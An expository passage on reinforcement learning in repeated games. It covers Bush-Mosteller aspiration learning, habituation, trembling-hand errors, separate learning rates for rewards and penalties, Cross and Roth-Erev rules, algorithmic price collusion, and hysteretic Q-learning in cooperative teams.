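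Macy and Flache found in their 2002 study that habituation made cooperation less stable and defection more stable, and that moving aspirations did not reach the range where mutual cooperation is the only stable outcome. Masuda and Nakamura later ran this version of the model for 1,000 rounds without mistakes, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Some pairs cooperated, but far less than under the modified rule they propose.

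In Flache and Macy's learning model, the pair can recover from a breakdown even when aspirations follow recent experience. They contrast the model with a psychological theory in which frequent norm violations irreversibly damage a relationship. Recovery is possible partly because aspirations lag behind events. Just after cooperation collapses, the aspiration level A is still close to 3, so a payoff of 1 is a severe penalty that pushes both players away from defection. How much this helps depends on how long A stays high and how strongly the players react in the meantime.

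### A proof of cooperation under other assumptions

In 1998 Karandikar, Mookherjee, Ray and Vega-Redondo proved that, in their model, moving aspirations lead two players to cooperate most of the time. The players adjust their aspirations slowly, as in the formula above with a small h, and rare random shocks displace those aspirations. Unlike the plain Bush-Mosteller rule, the model also gives players inertia, a bias towards repeating their last action.

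Shocks dislodge mutual defection more easily than they dislodge cooperation, because aspiration levels adjust slowly. When a pair has defected for so long that both aspiration levels have fallen to 1, a shock that slightly raises one player's level makes that player dissatisfied, and the player tries something else. This may lead the pair to mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3 while both still aspire to little more than 1, so both are satisfied and keep cooperating. If a shock instead moves a cooperating pair with aspiration levels of 3 to mutual defection, each player gets only 1. Their aspiration levels fall slowly, so both remain dissatisfied long enough to return to cooperation.

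Inertia can keep two satisfied players at an outcome they reached by luck, but under the plain rule they often leave it. If two players at the self-correcting equilibrium with A = 2 and l = 0.5 happen to both cooperate, the chance that both cooperate again in the next round is only about 28%. The theorem therefore does not extend to the plain rule, and the convergence proof by Izquierdo and colleagues cannot replace it here because it requires fixed aspirations.

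The theorem is part of a wider body of work on learners with inertia, which Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray reviewed in 2001. Izquierdo and colleagues report that mutual cooperation is the only long-run outcome in some of the settings this work covers.

Theorists can also ask which aspiration levels would be accurate, instead of modeling how they change. *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1994) requires each player's aspiration level to be consistent with its long-run average payoff. For two players who always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, that level is 3. At exactly 3, mutual cooperation no longer rewards a Bush-Mosteller learner, so an accurate aspiration level removes the stimulus that made cooperation stable.

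Aspirations can also depend on what others earn. Palomino and Vega-Redondo (1999), in *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, studied a large population whose members meet new partners every round. They all share one aspiration level, based on a statistic such as the population's average payoff. The more dissatisfied players are, the faster they switch actions. If they respond strongly enough, a constant fraction of the population, but not all of it, cooperates in the long run. Since partners change every round, this cooperation does not depend on two particular players learning together.

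### Cooperation within 100 rounds

Masuda and Nakamura kept the moving aspiration level and changed how strongly players react to it. They replaced the stimulus with

s = tanh[β(payoff − A)]

and let s alone determine the size of the step, without a separate learning rate. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and β controls how sensitive the player is. When β is large, even a moderate gap between payoff and aspiration produces a stimulus close to 1 or −1.

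The change is large even in the first round. In the simulations, T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and A starts at their average, 2.25. If a player has an even chance of cooperating, one round of mutual defection raises that chance to 0.73 in the earlier version with the highest permitted learning rate, and to 0.999 with β = 3. With β = 3, if only one player defects in the first round, both will almost certainly defect in the second, receive less than A, and almost certainly cooperate in the third. The pair no longer needs a lucky run of matching moves, and it becomes nearly certain to cooperate before habituation can weaken the reward.

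Players who react this strongly behave almost like win-stay, lose-shift players. If β were infinite and A stayed fixed between P and R, they would follow that strategy exactly.

In these simulations, pairs cooperated in a large share of rounds if h was small and β was above about 2.7, and 100 rounds were enough for this cooperation to develop. This largely held even when players carried out the wrong action 10% of the time. Cooperation was less common when h was large, but intermediate values still allowed it. With β = 3, raising h from near zero to about 0.25 barely changed the benefit-to-cost ratio needed for players to cooperate almost all the time.

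When the aspiration level adjusted very slowly (h below about 0.03), 1,000 rounds were too few to correct an unsuitable starting level, so pairs cooperated reliably only if A started between P and R. The range of h that works therefore depends partly on how long the players interact. This complicates any comparison with the theorem of Karandikar and colleagues, which concerns the long run.

Masuda and Nakamura cite a proof by Posch and colleagues that players who react as strongly as possible and adjust their aspirations very slowly establish cooperation if the temptation payoff, T, is not too large. Working through a single mistake suggests why. A cooperating player whose aspiration level is near R defects by accident and gets T, and in the next round both players defect and get P. If T + P exceeds 2R, the player's aspiration level ends up slightly above R after these two rounds, so the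 R it gets from returning to cooperation is less than it aspires to. With payoffs of 4, 3 and 1 for T, R and P, the aspiration level ends up slightly below R and cooperation resumes.

An aspiration level that adapts also changes how a learner plays against opponents that do not learn. With β = 3 and h = 0.3, Masuda and Nakamura found that their learner's payoff averaged about 1, its maximin, against a player that always defects. Win-stay, lose-shift with a fixed aspiration level averages only half as much. The learner does better because its aspiration level falls until mutual defection is acceptable, so it stops cooperating with a player that exploits it. Against a player that always cooperates, it averaged more than 4.5 out of a possible 5. Against tit-for-tat, it cooperated in only about half of all rounds and averaged about 2.5, although steady cooperation would have yielded 3.

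Habituation thus makes a pair of learners accept mutual defection, but it also protects a single learner from exploitation. Rising aspirations make a pair less satisfied with cooperation and lead a single learner to exploit anyone who never retaliates. Frequent cooperation between two such learners is therefore no evidence that either would cooperate with a more trusting partner.

### Whether such learners spread

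These results don't show whether such learners would take over a population. Masuda and Nakamura tested this by adding 25 learners to 2,560 players with fixed memory-one strategies, in which each move depends only on the previous round. Players with higher payoffs were more likely to have their strategies copied. In typical runs, the learners took over the population.

Tanabe and Masuda (2011), in *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels*, began from a less favorable position. Their 500 players initially had aspiration levels below S, did not adjust them, and defected in the first round. Each pair played 200 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0. Players could pass on their starting aspiration level and h, with small random changes, but not what they had learned during play.

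Without habituation, selection tends to get stuck. A population with aspirations between P and R follows win-stay, lose-shift and earns about 4 per round. A population with aspirations between S and P is satisfied with mutual defection, and it is also stable when 3P exceeds R + 2S, as it does here (6 compared with 4). A mutant that aspires to slightly more than P (2) does worse against these players than they do against each other, so small mutations cannot move the population from the lower range to the higher one.

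Habituation provides a way across, but only if players sometimes make mistakes. Without mistakes, two defecting players with low aspirations come to expect exactly 2 and never leave. Tanabe and Masuda worked out what one accidental act of cooperation does if reactions are as strong as possible. With h = 0.1, the sequence runs as follows:

1. Both players aspire to about 2. One cooperates by mistake and gets 0, while the other defects and gets 5. Their aspiration levels become 1.8 and 2.3.
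2. Both defect and get 2. This satisfies the player who made the mistake but disappoints its partner, who switches to cooperation.
3. The partner cooperates and gets 0, while the player who made the mistake gets 5. Both aspiration levels are now above 2, at about 2.14 and 2.04.
4. Both defect and get 2, which now disappoints both. In the following round they both cooperate.

If h is too large, the payoff of 0 in the third round pulls the partner's aspiration level back below 2, so mutual defection satisfies the partner again. For these payoffs, the escape works only if h is below 1 − √(2/3), or about 0.184.

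In the evolutionary simulations, h rose first. Under the main settings, its average passed 0.1 after about 26,000 generations, with at most one player taking over another's traits in each. The average starting aspiration level passed 2 after about 376,000 generations. Players could then cooperate almost from the start instead of waiting for a mistake to help them. The average h fell sharply at that transition and then drifted up and down, because learning now neither helped nor harmed players. These timings come from only five runs and varied widely. With smaller mutations in the aspiration level, one of five runs had not completed the change after two million generations.

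Selection therefore favored learning more as a way to reach cooperation than as a permanent trait. When Tanabe and Masuda made learning costly, h rose and then declined once players had inherited suitable aspirations. If the cost was high, h often didn't rise enough to start the process. A lone learner also gained little in a population of defectors, because it needed another learner to establish cooperation. When players carried out the wrong action by mistake as often as 10% of the time, those with aspirations below P could invade a cooperative population.

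Tanabe and Masuda fixed β at 3 for every player because that value supports cooperation. Their simulations show that selection can produce suitable aspirations among learners that already react strongly, but do not show that selection would produce the strong reactions.

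## Learning speed and mistakes

Masuda and Nakamura's learners cooperated within 100 rounds because they reacted strongly to each payoff. In the plain Bush-Mosteller rule, the learning rate l sets the strength of the reaction and greatly affects how long a pair takes to escape mutual defection. Izquierdo and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs at each learning rate they compared, using the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and an aspiration level A of 2. All players began with a 0.5 probability of cooperating. With l = 0.5, nearly all pairs were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. With l = 1/16, the players' probabilities of cooperating still clustered around the self-correcting equilibrium of 0.37 after 2,097,152 rounds.

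### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The slow pairs also end up cooperating if they play long enough. The 2007 theorem of Izquierdo and colleagues, which guarantees cooperation when both aspiration levels lie between the maximin and R, holds for any learning rate between 0 and 1. It also covers pairs whose aspiration levels are above the maximin but for whom no outcome satisfies both players. Such a pair never settles, but the share of time it spends in each state approaches a fixed value regardless of where it started.

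Izquierdo (2008) reports in *Advancing Learning and Evolutionary Game Theory with an Application to Social Dilemmas* that the theorem extends to groups. If learners in a finite population meet in random pairs and have aspiration levels between the maximin and R, every learner's probability of cooperating eventually approaches 1, though this takes longer in larger groups.

Izquierdo and colleagues use three time scales, borrowed from the economists Binmore and Samuelson, to describe how the pair approaches its end state. In the medium run, the pair moves from its starting point towards the first equilibrium near which it will linger. In the long run, it stays near that equilibrium. It behaves as the theorem predicts only in the ultralong run. Fast learners pass through these stages so quickly that distinguishing them is of little use, but slow learners can spend millions of rounds in the long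 run.

### Slow learners follow the average

In the medium run, slow learners stay close to the smooth path of expected changes. How far they have moved along it depends on the learning rate, l, multiplied by the number of rounds, so halving l doubles the rounds needed to reach a given point but leaves the path unchanged. Izquierdo also shows that the pair's typical distance from this path shrinks with the square root of l, so players who learn a quarter as fast stray half as far.

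Such players do not stay highly cooperative for long, even if they start that way. In the prisoner's dilemma with A = 2 and l = 1/16, the probability of cooperating on the smooth path falls from 0.9 to 0.5 in about 37 rounds, and then continues towards 0.37. Around that level, a player's probability of cooperating varies with a standard deviation of roughly 0.06, so returning to 0.9 would take a rise of about nine standard deviations.

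Izquierdo proves that the smooth path for slow learning leads away from any outcome that satisfies both players but is not a Nash equilibrium of the single game. Mutual cooperation is such an outcome in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken. In Stag Hunt it is a Nash equilibrium, but with an aspiration level of A = 2 the path still leads away, because a payoff of 3 for hunting hare alone rewards defection. Slow learners with this aspiration level therefore get stuck in all three games.

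The lucky run of matching moves that frees a pair also has to be longer when learning is slow. With A = 2 in the prisoner's dilemma, each match closes a fraction l/2 of the distance to certain cooperation. At l = 0.5, seven matches in a row raise both players' probability of cooperating from 0.37 to above 0.9, and the chance of such a run is about 3.6%. At l = 1/16, they need 59 in a row, and the chance is about one in a trillion. The slow pair's true chance is somewhat better because it could also reach that level with a few mismatches, but it would still need a very long stretch in which matches far outnumber mismatches. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the length of the run needed, which roughly squares its probability.

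Learning rates also matter for Q-learning agents, where Barfuss and Meylahn examined how they affect the chance of learning a cooperative equilibrium.

### The chance of never defecting again

The 44% chance that two fast learners at 0.9 never defect again comes from a short calculation, which also shows how much worse slow learners do. Each player starts with a 0.1 probability of defecting, and every round of mutual cooperation multiplies this by 1 − 0.5l. After n such rounds it is 0.1(1 − 0.5l)ⁿ. Both players must cooperate in every round, so the chance that neither ever defects again is the product of

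[1 − 0.1(1 − 0.5l)ⁿ]²

over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. At l = 0.5, the first three factors are 0.81, 0.86 and 0.89. They approach 1 so quickly that the infinite product is about 0.44. At l = 1/16, the factors start at the same 0.81 but approach 1 much more slowly, and the product is only about 0.0014. The other figures in the table come from the same formulas.

| Learning rate | Matches in a row needed to go from 0.37 to above 0.9 | Chance of that run | Chance of never defecting again, starting from 0.9 |
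|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 3.6% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 14 | 0.12% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 59 | About one in a trillion | 0.14% |

Slow learning therefore makes a pair very unlikely to reach cooperation, and it leaves a pair that does reach it exposed to defections for much longer.

Near full cooperation, players move away from it on average, at any learning rate l. Let d be each player's small probability of defecting. Most rounds bring mutual cooperation, which raises the probability of cooperating by dl/2. A one-sided defection has a probability of about 2d and lowers the probability of cooperating by almost l, so it contributes an average fall of about 2dl. This is four times the average rise, however small d is, because a smaller d makes falls rarer and rises smaller in the same proportion.

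The chance of a fall, however, depends on the learning rate. If both players keep cooperating, their probabilities of defecting, summed over all future rounds, come to about 4d/l. When d is much smaller than l, this sum is close to zero and the pair will probably never defect again. At l = 1/16, players would have to start at about 0.987 instead of 0.9 to have the same 44% chance of never defecting as the fast learners. Slow learners usually have several setbacks before they get that close to full cooperation, so the average describes them well. Fast learners can get there in a few lucky rounds, before any setback occurs.

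### Why some simulations seemed to lock in exactly

Rounding error can make a simulated pair lock in exactly because computers store numbers with limited precision. Izquierdo and Polhill (2006) explain in *Is Your Model Susceptible to Floating-Point Errors?* that standard double-precision numbers have about 16 significant digits, and that the computer rounds the result of each calculation to the nearest number it can store. If a player's probability of cooperating starts at 0.5 and l = 0.5, about 125 rounds of unbroken cooperation bring that probability within 10⁻¹⁶ of 1. Depending on how the program carries out the update, the stored probability may then round to exactly 1, and the simulated player can no longer choose to defect.

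Such a rounding error would barely change the share of runs that Macy and Flache counted as cooperative, because the chance of another defection is only about one in a quadrillion by the time rounding matters.

### One slip in a cooperating pair

So far the players have always carried out the action they chose. Izquierdo and colleagues also studied players with what game theorists call "trembling hands", who sometimes take the other action by mistake. If the rule gives a player a probability p of cooperating and the player errs with probability ε, it actually cooperates with probability

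(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

The player learns from the action it took, even if it took that action by mistake. If it defects by accident and receives a payoff of 4, it becomes more likely to choose to defect in the next round.

With ε = 0.001, one of two players who have settled into cooperation will defect by mistake about once every 500 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma with A = 2, this mistake lowers p for both players from almost 1 to about 0.5 if l = 0.5, and to about 0.75 if l = 0.25. Slower learners lose less but take longer to recover, and these two effects nearly cancel. Even if neither player makes another mistake, the chance that both cooperate in every later round is about 0.8% at l = 0.5 and 1.4% at l = 0.25, and it stays below 2% at lower learning rates. The mistake therefore usually leads to further defections, and the pair may fall back towards the self-correcting equilibrium.

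The damage this does depends on how quickly the pair can escape again. In the simulations with ε = 0.001, pairs with l = 0.5 repeatedly lost cooperation and returned to it, while pairs with l = 0.25 usually needed many rounds to return. Raising the error rate lowered average cooperation because the players rarely had time to build the long runs of mutual cooperation that stabilize it.

If each player has a fixed chance of erring in every round, no pair can settle into permanent cooperation. The pair instead has a single long-run distribution over states, whatever its starting point. With A = 2, this distribution concentrates near mutual cooperation as errors become rarer, because no other outcome satisfies both players. But errors must be much rarer than escapes from the self-correcting equilibrium. At l = 1/16, pairs typically need far more than two million rounds to escape, so even one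 error every two million rounds would keep them near 0.37 most of the time.

### One slip in a defecting pair

Mistakes harm cooperation more when mutual defection also satisfies both players. In the earlier example with A = 0.5 and l = 0.5, about 70% of pairs that started at 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma settled into mutual cooperation. Adding small errors changes this result completely in the long run.

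Suppose first that both players are almost certain to cooperate and one defects by accident. It receives 4, the strongest possible reward, and its probability of cooperating falls from nearly 1 to about 0.5. Its partner receives 0, a weak penalty at this aspiration level, and its probability of cooperating falls only to about 0.93. The player who defected now has an even chance of defecting again. If it does so while its partner cooperates, another payoff of 4 lowers its probability of cooperating to 0.25. A single mistake can therefore lead to mutual defection.

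Now suppose that both players are almost certain to defect and one cooperates by accident. It receives 0, which makes it slightly less likely to cooperate again. Its partner receives 4 for defecting, which halves its already small chance of cooperating. The players would move away from defection only if both cooperated in the same round. Each would then receive 3, and its probability of cooperating would rise from nearly 0 to about 0.36.

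With ε = 0.001, one of two cooperating players slips about once in 500 rounds, while two defecting players slip together about once in a million. Neither event always moves the pair to the other outcome. Halving ε makes single slips half as common and double slips a quarter as common, so rarer mistakes favor mutual defection even more strongly, although the pair takes longer to move from one outcome to the other.

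An outcome is "stochastically stable" if the pair spends a substantial share of its time near that outcome in the long run, even as the error rate approaches zero. Izquierdo and colleagues averaged 10,000 simulated runs for each of several error rates and concluded that mutual defection appears to be the only stochastically stable outcome here. They did not prove this, and they left the general question of which outcomes persist under small errors to future work. The counting argument above also suggests this conclusion. It implies, too, that the 0.9 starting probability, which favors cooperation when players make no mistakes, eventually stops mattering when they do.

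Izquierdo connects this case with a broader pattern in research on learning in games, that the most stable outcomes tend to be those where a player who deviates alone hurts itself but not the other player. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma fits this pattern, because a player who cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1 and its partner gets 4. Mutual cooperation does not fit it, because a player who defects alone gains and its partner loses.

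In Stag Hunt, a player who abandons mutual cooperation hurts both itself and its partner. With A = 0.5 and l = 0.5, a hunter who goes after a hare by mistake gets 3, which still counts as a reward, so its probability of hunting stag falls from nearly 1 to about 0.64. This drop is smaller than in the prisoner's dilemma, so the pair will recover more often. But one mistake can still lead to mutual defection, while going from mutual defection to mutual cooperation takes two mistakes in the same round. By the same counting argument, sufficiently rare mistakes should favor mutual defection in Stag Hunt too, even though mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium that gives both players their highest payoff.

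## Learning from rewards compared with learning from penalties

The Bush-Mosteller learners considered so far react equally fast to good and bad outcomes, but some AI methods deliberately give more weight to good ones. The relative weight matters in the prisoner's dilemma with an aspiration level A of 2, because penalties drive the players out of mutual defection and rewards keep them cooperating.

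If players ignored penalties, they would learn nothing from mutual defection and would never change their behavior against a constant defector. If they ignored rewards, they would learn nothing from mutual cooperation, so two players who each cooperated with probability 0.9 would face an 18% risk of a one-sided defection in every round, however long they had already cooperated.

### Two learning rates

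The learning rate is l₊ after a reward and l₋ after a penalty. The derivation below is an original, unpublished extension of the expected-change calculation in Izquierdo and colleagues. It assumes a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and A = 2, in which each player cooperates with probability x.

| What happens | Probability | Change in the player's x |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | x² | +(1 − x)l₊/2 |
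| Both defect | (1 − x)² | +(1 − x)l₋/2 |
| The player defects on a cooperator | x(1 − x) | −xl₊ |
| The player cooperates with a defector | x(1 − x) | −xl₋ |

Multiplying each change by its probability and adding up the two rewards gives

−x²(1 − x)l₊/2

The two penalties add up to

(1 − x)l₋/2 × [(1 − x)² − 2x²]

The total for rewards is negative at every x between 0 and 1. On average, then, rewards reduce cooperation in this game, because defecting on a cooperator earns a reward twice as strong as mutual cooperation does. Penalties raise cooperation when x is below about 0.41 and lower it above that. The two totals cancel at

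x = 1/(1 + √(2 + l₊/l₋))

The self-correcting equilibrium lies at 0.37 when the learning rates for rewards (l₊) and penalties (l₋) are equal, as before. It falls to 0.33 when rewards count double and rises to 0.39 when penalties count double. It approaches 0.41 as l₊ shrinks towards zero, and 0 as l₋ shrinks towards zero.

The formula describes average motion, which leaves out the runs of luck that let pairs escape from the self-correcting equilibrium. An analyst who relied on the formula alone would recommend learners that react mainly to penalties. The next table gives the chance that a pair starting at its own self-correcting equilibrium climbs above 0.9 without a mismatch, and the chance that a pair starting at 0.9 never defects again.

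| l₊ | l₋ | Self-correcting equilibrium | Unbroken climb to above 0.9 | Never defecting again from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 3.6% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.6% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.6% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.12% | 19% |

In the two middle rows, the pair with stronger reactions to rewards starts at a lower level of cooperation but is more than twice as likely to reach mutual cooperation and more than twice as likely to stay there. Penalties matter mostly at the beginning, when most matching moves are mutual defections. Later, most matching moves are mutual cooperation, and l₊ determines how much each one increases the pair's tendency to cooperate. l₋ has no effect on the last column, because a pair that never defects again receives no more penalties.

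Reacting quickly to penalties still helps. With l₊ at 0.5, doubling l₋ from 0.25 to 0.5 more than doubles the chance of an unbroken climb. The figures exclude climbs that reach 0.9 despite a mismatch, so the true chances of reaching 0.9 are somewhat higher.

### The balance in Chicken and Stag Hunt

The same steps give a self-correcting equilibrium at 1/(1 + √((1 + l₊/l₋)/2)) in Chicken and at 1/(1 + √(2 − l₊/l₋)) in Stag Hunt, again with A = 2.

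| Weight of rewards and penalties | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards close to zero | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Penalties count double | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Equal | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rewards count double | 0.33 | 0.45 | None |

The opposite happens in Stag Hunt because the game contains no greed. Mutual cooperation earns the largest payoff, so on average rewards push the players towards cooperation. When the learning rate for rewards is at least twice the rate for penalties, the expected change in cooperation is positive at every level below 1. Even slow learners then end up cooperating, whereas they get stuck at a cooperation level of 0.5 when the two rates are equal.

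In Chicken, strong reactions to rewards make a driver who has just profited from going straight more likely to go straight again. Two drivers crash in about 30% of their meetings at 0.45, compared with 21% at 0.54.

### When every payoff is a reward

A learner can also be insensitive to penalties because its aspiration level is so low that it never receives any. The economist John Cross studied this case in 1973. His rule is the Bush-Mosteller rule with only positive stimuli, so every action becomes more likely after the player takes it, and a larger payoff produces a larger increase.

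Suppose A = −1 in the prisoner's dilemma above. The stimuli are then 1 for defecting on a cooperator, 0.8 for mutual cooperation, 0.4 for mutual defection and 0.2 for cooperating with a defector. After mutual defection, a player with A = −1 becomes more likely to defect, while a player with A = 2 who ignores penalties learns nothing. If both players cooperate with probability 0.1, cooperation falls four times as fast on average between Cross learners with A = −1 as between players with A = 2 who ignore penalties and have the same learning rate.

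With positive stimuli only, the expected change in x takes a simple form:

lx(1 − x) × (average stimulus from cooperating − average stimulus from defecting)

Apart from a constant factor, this is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory. In biology, it describes a population in which each type's share grows if that type earns more than the population average and shrinks if it earns less. For a Cross learner, the share is the probability of choosing an action. *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (Borgers and Sarin, 1997) proved that a version of the Bush-Mosteller model approaches this equation as its steps become small and frequent.

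Under the equation, cooperation dies out in the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting has a payoff 1 higher than cooperating whatever the partner does, so the expected change in x is −lx(1 − x)/5. Mutual defection is now a reward, so nothing opposes the decline. In the other two games, slow Cross learners end up much as slow learners with A = 0.5 do. The result in Stag Hunt depends on where they start, and in Chicken one driver usually yields.

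Fast Cross learners can depart completely from the equation's predictions, because all four outcomes satisfy both players and any of them can become permanent. With l = 0.5 and even starting odds, there is about a 4.7% chance that both players cooperate in every round. With l = 1/16, the chance is below one in ten billion. This is consistent with Borgers and Sarin's theorem, which covers small steps over a finite time.

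### Cross learners that choose among strategies

*Pigouvian Algorithmic Platform Design* (Norman, 2023) seems to contradict the replicator equation. It reports that Cross learners reliably learn to collude in a prisoner's dilemma. The paper concerns firms that let algorithms set their prices, so cooperation there means keeping prices high at the customers' expense.

Norman's learners, however, choose among the 16 rules that fix a move for each possible outcome of the previous round, rather than simply choosing to cooperate or defect. Once both have picked a rule, the two rules play each other indefinitely, and each learner updates only afterwards, based on its average profit. The payoffs T, R, P and S are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Norman ran 100 simulations of 50,000 updates each, starting from equal weight on all 16 rules. With small steps, nearly all the weight ended on grim trigger, which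 here means cooperating only if both players cooperated in the previous round.

This is compatible with the replicator equation, because defection no longer dominates. The payoffs explain why always defecting loses its advantage. Each repeated game begins from a random previous round, so two grim-trigger players cooperate forever in a quarter of games and defect forever in the rest:

| | Against always cooperate | Against grim trigger | Against always defect |
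|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger earns | 0.475 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Always defect earns | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Always defecting does better than grim trigger only against unconditional cooperators. That advantage fades as learners give up unconditional cooperation, and grim trigger earns more whenever both players use it.

The table also shows that the collusion is limited, since a pair that earns 0.25 each is only a quarter of the way from mutual defection (0.2) to mutual cooperation (0.4). Norman acknowledges this, and notes that the same pair colludes fully if it starts from a cooperative round. He does not explain why the learners select grim trigger. His theorem establishes only that the resting points of slow Cross learning are Nash equilibria of the game between rules, and always defecting is also one of those equilibria.

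With large steps, the simulated learners often ended on pairs of rules that were not in equilibrium, as one would expect of fast learners that lock in by chance. Norman also tested a tax equal to each firm's expected profit plus the accompanying loss to society. Under this tax, the weight moved mostly to always defecting, as a regulator would want here.

Norman's result therefore holds for learners that choose among repeated-game strategies, but it gives no reason to expect cooperation from Cross learners that choose a move each round.

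### Roth-Erev learning and fixation

The economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev proposed a rule in which players also learn from rewards alone, but more slowly as they gain experience. A player keeps a running total, called a propensity, for each action. After each round, it adds its payoff to the propensity of the action it took. The probability that it takes an action is that action's propensity divided by the sum of all propensities.

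Payoffs must be positive, so adding 1 to each payoff in the prisoner's dilemma gives 5, 4, 2 and 1. A player with a propensity of 10 for each action cooperates with probability 0.5. One round of mutual cooperation adds the payoff of 4 to its propensity to cooperate, which rises to 14, and its probability of cooperating rises to 14/24, or about 0.58. In general, if the propensities sum to Q before a round, a payoff u moves the probability of the chosen action a fraction u/(Q + u) of the way to 1. That fraction is one sixth for the first mutual cooperation, but only about 0.4% once Q has grown to 1,000.

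The expected change again follows the replicator equation, but these learners cannot lock into cooperation by luck. Suppose the player above cooperates every round. Its probability of defecting after n rounds is 10/(20 + 4n), which is still 2.4% after 100 rounds and 0.25% after 1,000. These probabilities shrink so slowly that their sum over all future rounds is infinite, so the player is certain to defect again eventually. For a Bush-Mosteller pair with A = 2 and l = 0.5 that starts from even odds, the probability of defecting after 100 rounds of cooperation would be below one in a trillion, and the sum over all future rounds is finite, so the pair can lock into cooperation.

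Hopkins and Posch (2003) proved in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning* that Roth-Erev learners have no chance of converging to a state that is not a Nash equilibrium if every action starts with a positive propensity. They also cite a proof by Alan Beggs that such learners abandon dominated actions, which earn less than some alternative whatever the other players do. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players therefore learn to defect.

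The proof required care because the average motion of a random process does not by itself determine where the process ends up. Hopkins and Posch illustrate this with a variant by the economist Brian Arthur, in which players rescale their propensities so that the sum after n rounds is nC, for some constant C. Suppose one action always gives a payoff of 2 and the other always gives 1, whatever the other player does. If C is below 1, two such players have a positive chance of settling permanently on the inferior action. When C is small, each payoff changes a player's choice probabilities more, so the probability of trying the better action can vanish before the player has learned its value. In games with two players and two actions, this problem does not arise if C exceeds every payoff.

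Flache and Macy pointed out another property of Roth-Erev learning, which they call fixation. If payoffs below an aspiration level subtract from a propensity instead of adding to it, learning slows down after successes and speeds up after failures. This happens because successes increase the sum of the propensities, which makes each new outcome matter less, while failures reduce that sum. Under the Bush-Mosteller rule, the learning rate stays the same no matter how many successes came before.

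Fixation could help with both jobs. Let each payoff minus 2 be added to the propensity of the chosen action, using the original payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. A player with propensities of 5 and 5 who suffers one mutual defection cooperates next with probability 5/9, or 0.56. If earlier failures have worn both propensities down to 2, the same penalty raises its probability of cooperating from 0.5 to 0.67. After a long success the player hardly reacts. With a propensity of 50 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, it cooperates with probability 0.91, and one successful defection lowers this only to 0.88. A Bush-Mosteller player with l = 0.5 would fall to 0.45. (The version with subtraction needs a lower limit, because propensities cannot become negative.)

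But fixation only delays the erosion of cooperation, because a player who defects on a cooperator still earns twice the reward of mutual cooperation. In the successful pair just described, each player's small probability of defecting grows on average by about 1/55 of its current value per round, where 55 is the sum of the player's propensities. Cooperation declines more slowly the longer the pair has cooperated.

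Flache and Macy combined the two rules in a General Reinforcement Learning model that includes each as a special case, and they concluded that stochastic collusion can occur under both. Izquierdo and colleagues cite the same model as evidence that self-reinforcing and self-correcting equilibria are not unique to the Bush-Mosteller rule.

### Optimistic learners in teams

AI researchers adopted separate learning rates to address a different problem. In a team with a shared reward, an agent may choose the right action and still get a bad result because a teammate was experimenting. An independent learner can't tell whether its own action or its teammate's caused the bad result, so it may abandon an action that is best for the team.

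In 2007 Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Hysteretic Q-Learning*, proposed a remedy for teams of robots. Q-learning stores an estimated value for each action. In a repeated game without changing situations, it moves the estimate Q towards the latest reward r by a fraction of the gap between them. The hysteretic version uses two fractions:

- If r is at least Q, the new estimate is Q + α(r − Q).
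- If r is below Q, the new estimate is Q + β(r − Q), where β is smaller than α.

Suppose a risky action earns the team 10 if the teammate also takes it and −30 otherwise, and the teammate takes it half the time. A safe action always earns 5. An ordinary Q-learner values the risky action at its average, −10, and plays safe. A hysteretic learner uses a higher learning rate for upward corrections (α = 0.1) than for downward ones (β = 0.01). Its value for the risky action balances where 0.1(10 − Q) = 0.01(Q + 30), at about 6.4. Because this is more than 5, two hysteretic learners would both come to prefer the risky action, and once both take it, the team earns 10 every time.

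Matignon and colleagues tested the method with those two rates on games with penalties for miscoordination. In the Climbing game, the agents receive a severe penalty if only one of them attempts the best joint action. In the Penalty game, two joint actions are equally good, and the agents lose 100 if one aims for the first and the other for the second. Each percentage is the share of 3,000 trials, each 7,500 rounds long, that ended on a best joint action.

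| Method | Climbing game | Penalty game |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 12.1% | 64% |
| Distributed Q-learning (ignores bad results) | 95.8% | 50.6% |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 99.5% | 99.8% |

Distributed Q-learning, an earlier method by Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller, sets β to zero. It nearly solves the Climbing game but fails in the Penalty game. Because the agents never learn from bad results, they value both good actions equally and match only by chance. Penalties are therefore useful even in a team. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that hysteretic learning lies between ordinary and distributed Q-learning. It becomes ordinary Q-learning as β approaches α, and distributed Q-learning as β approaches 0 and α approaches 1.

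Hysteretic learners also did better on harder tasks. When four simulated predators with limited vision had to surround a prey, ordinary Q-learners had not found even a mediocre strategy after ten million steps, while hysteretic learners levelled off after about five million, at 115 captures per 1,000 steps. Ordinary Q-learning did almost as well when coordination was easier, as in a task where two robots kept a ball in the middle of a table.

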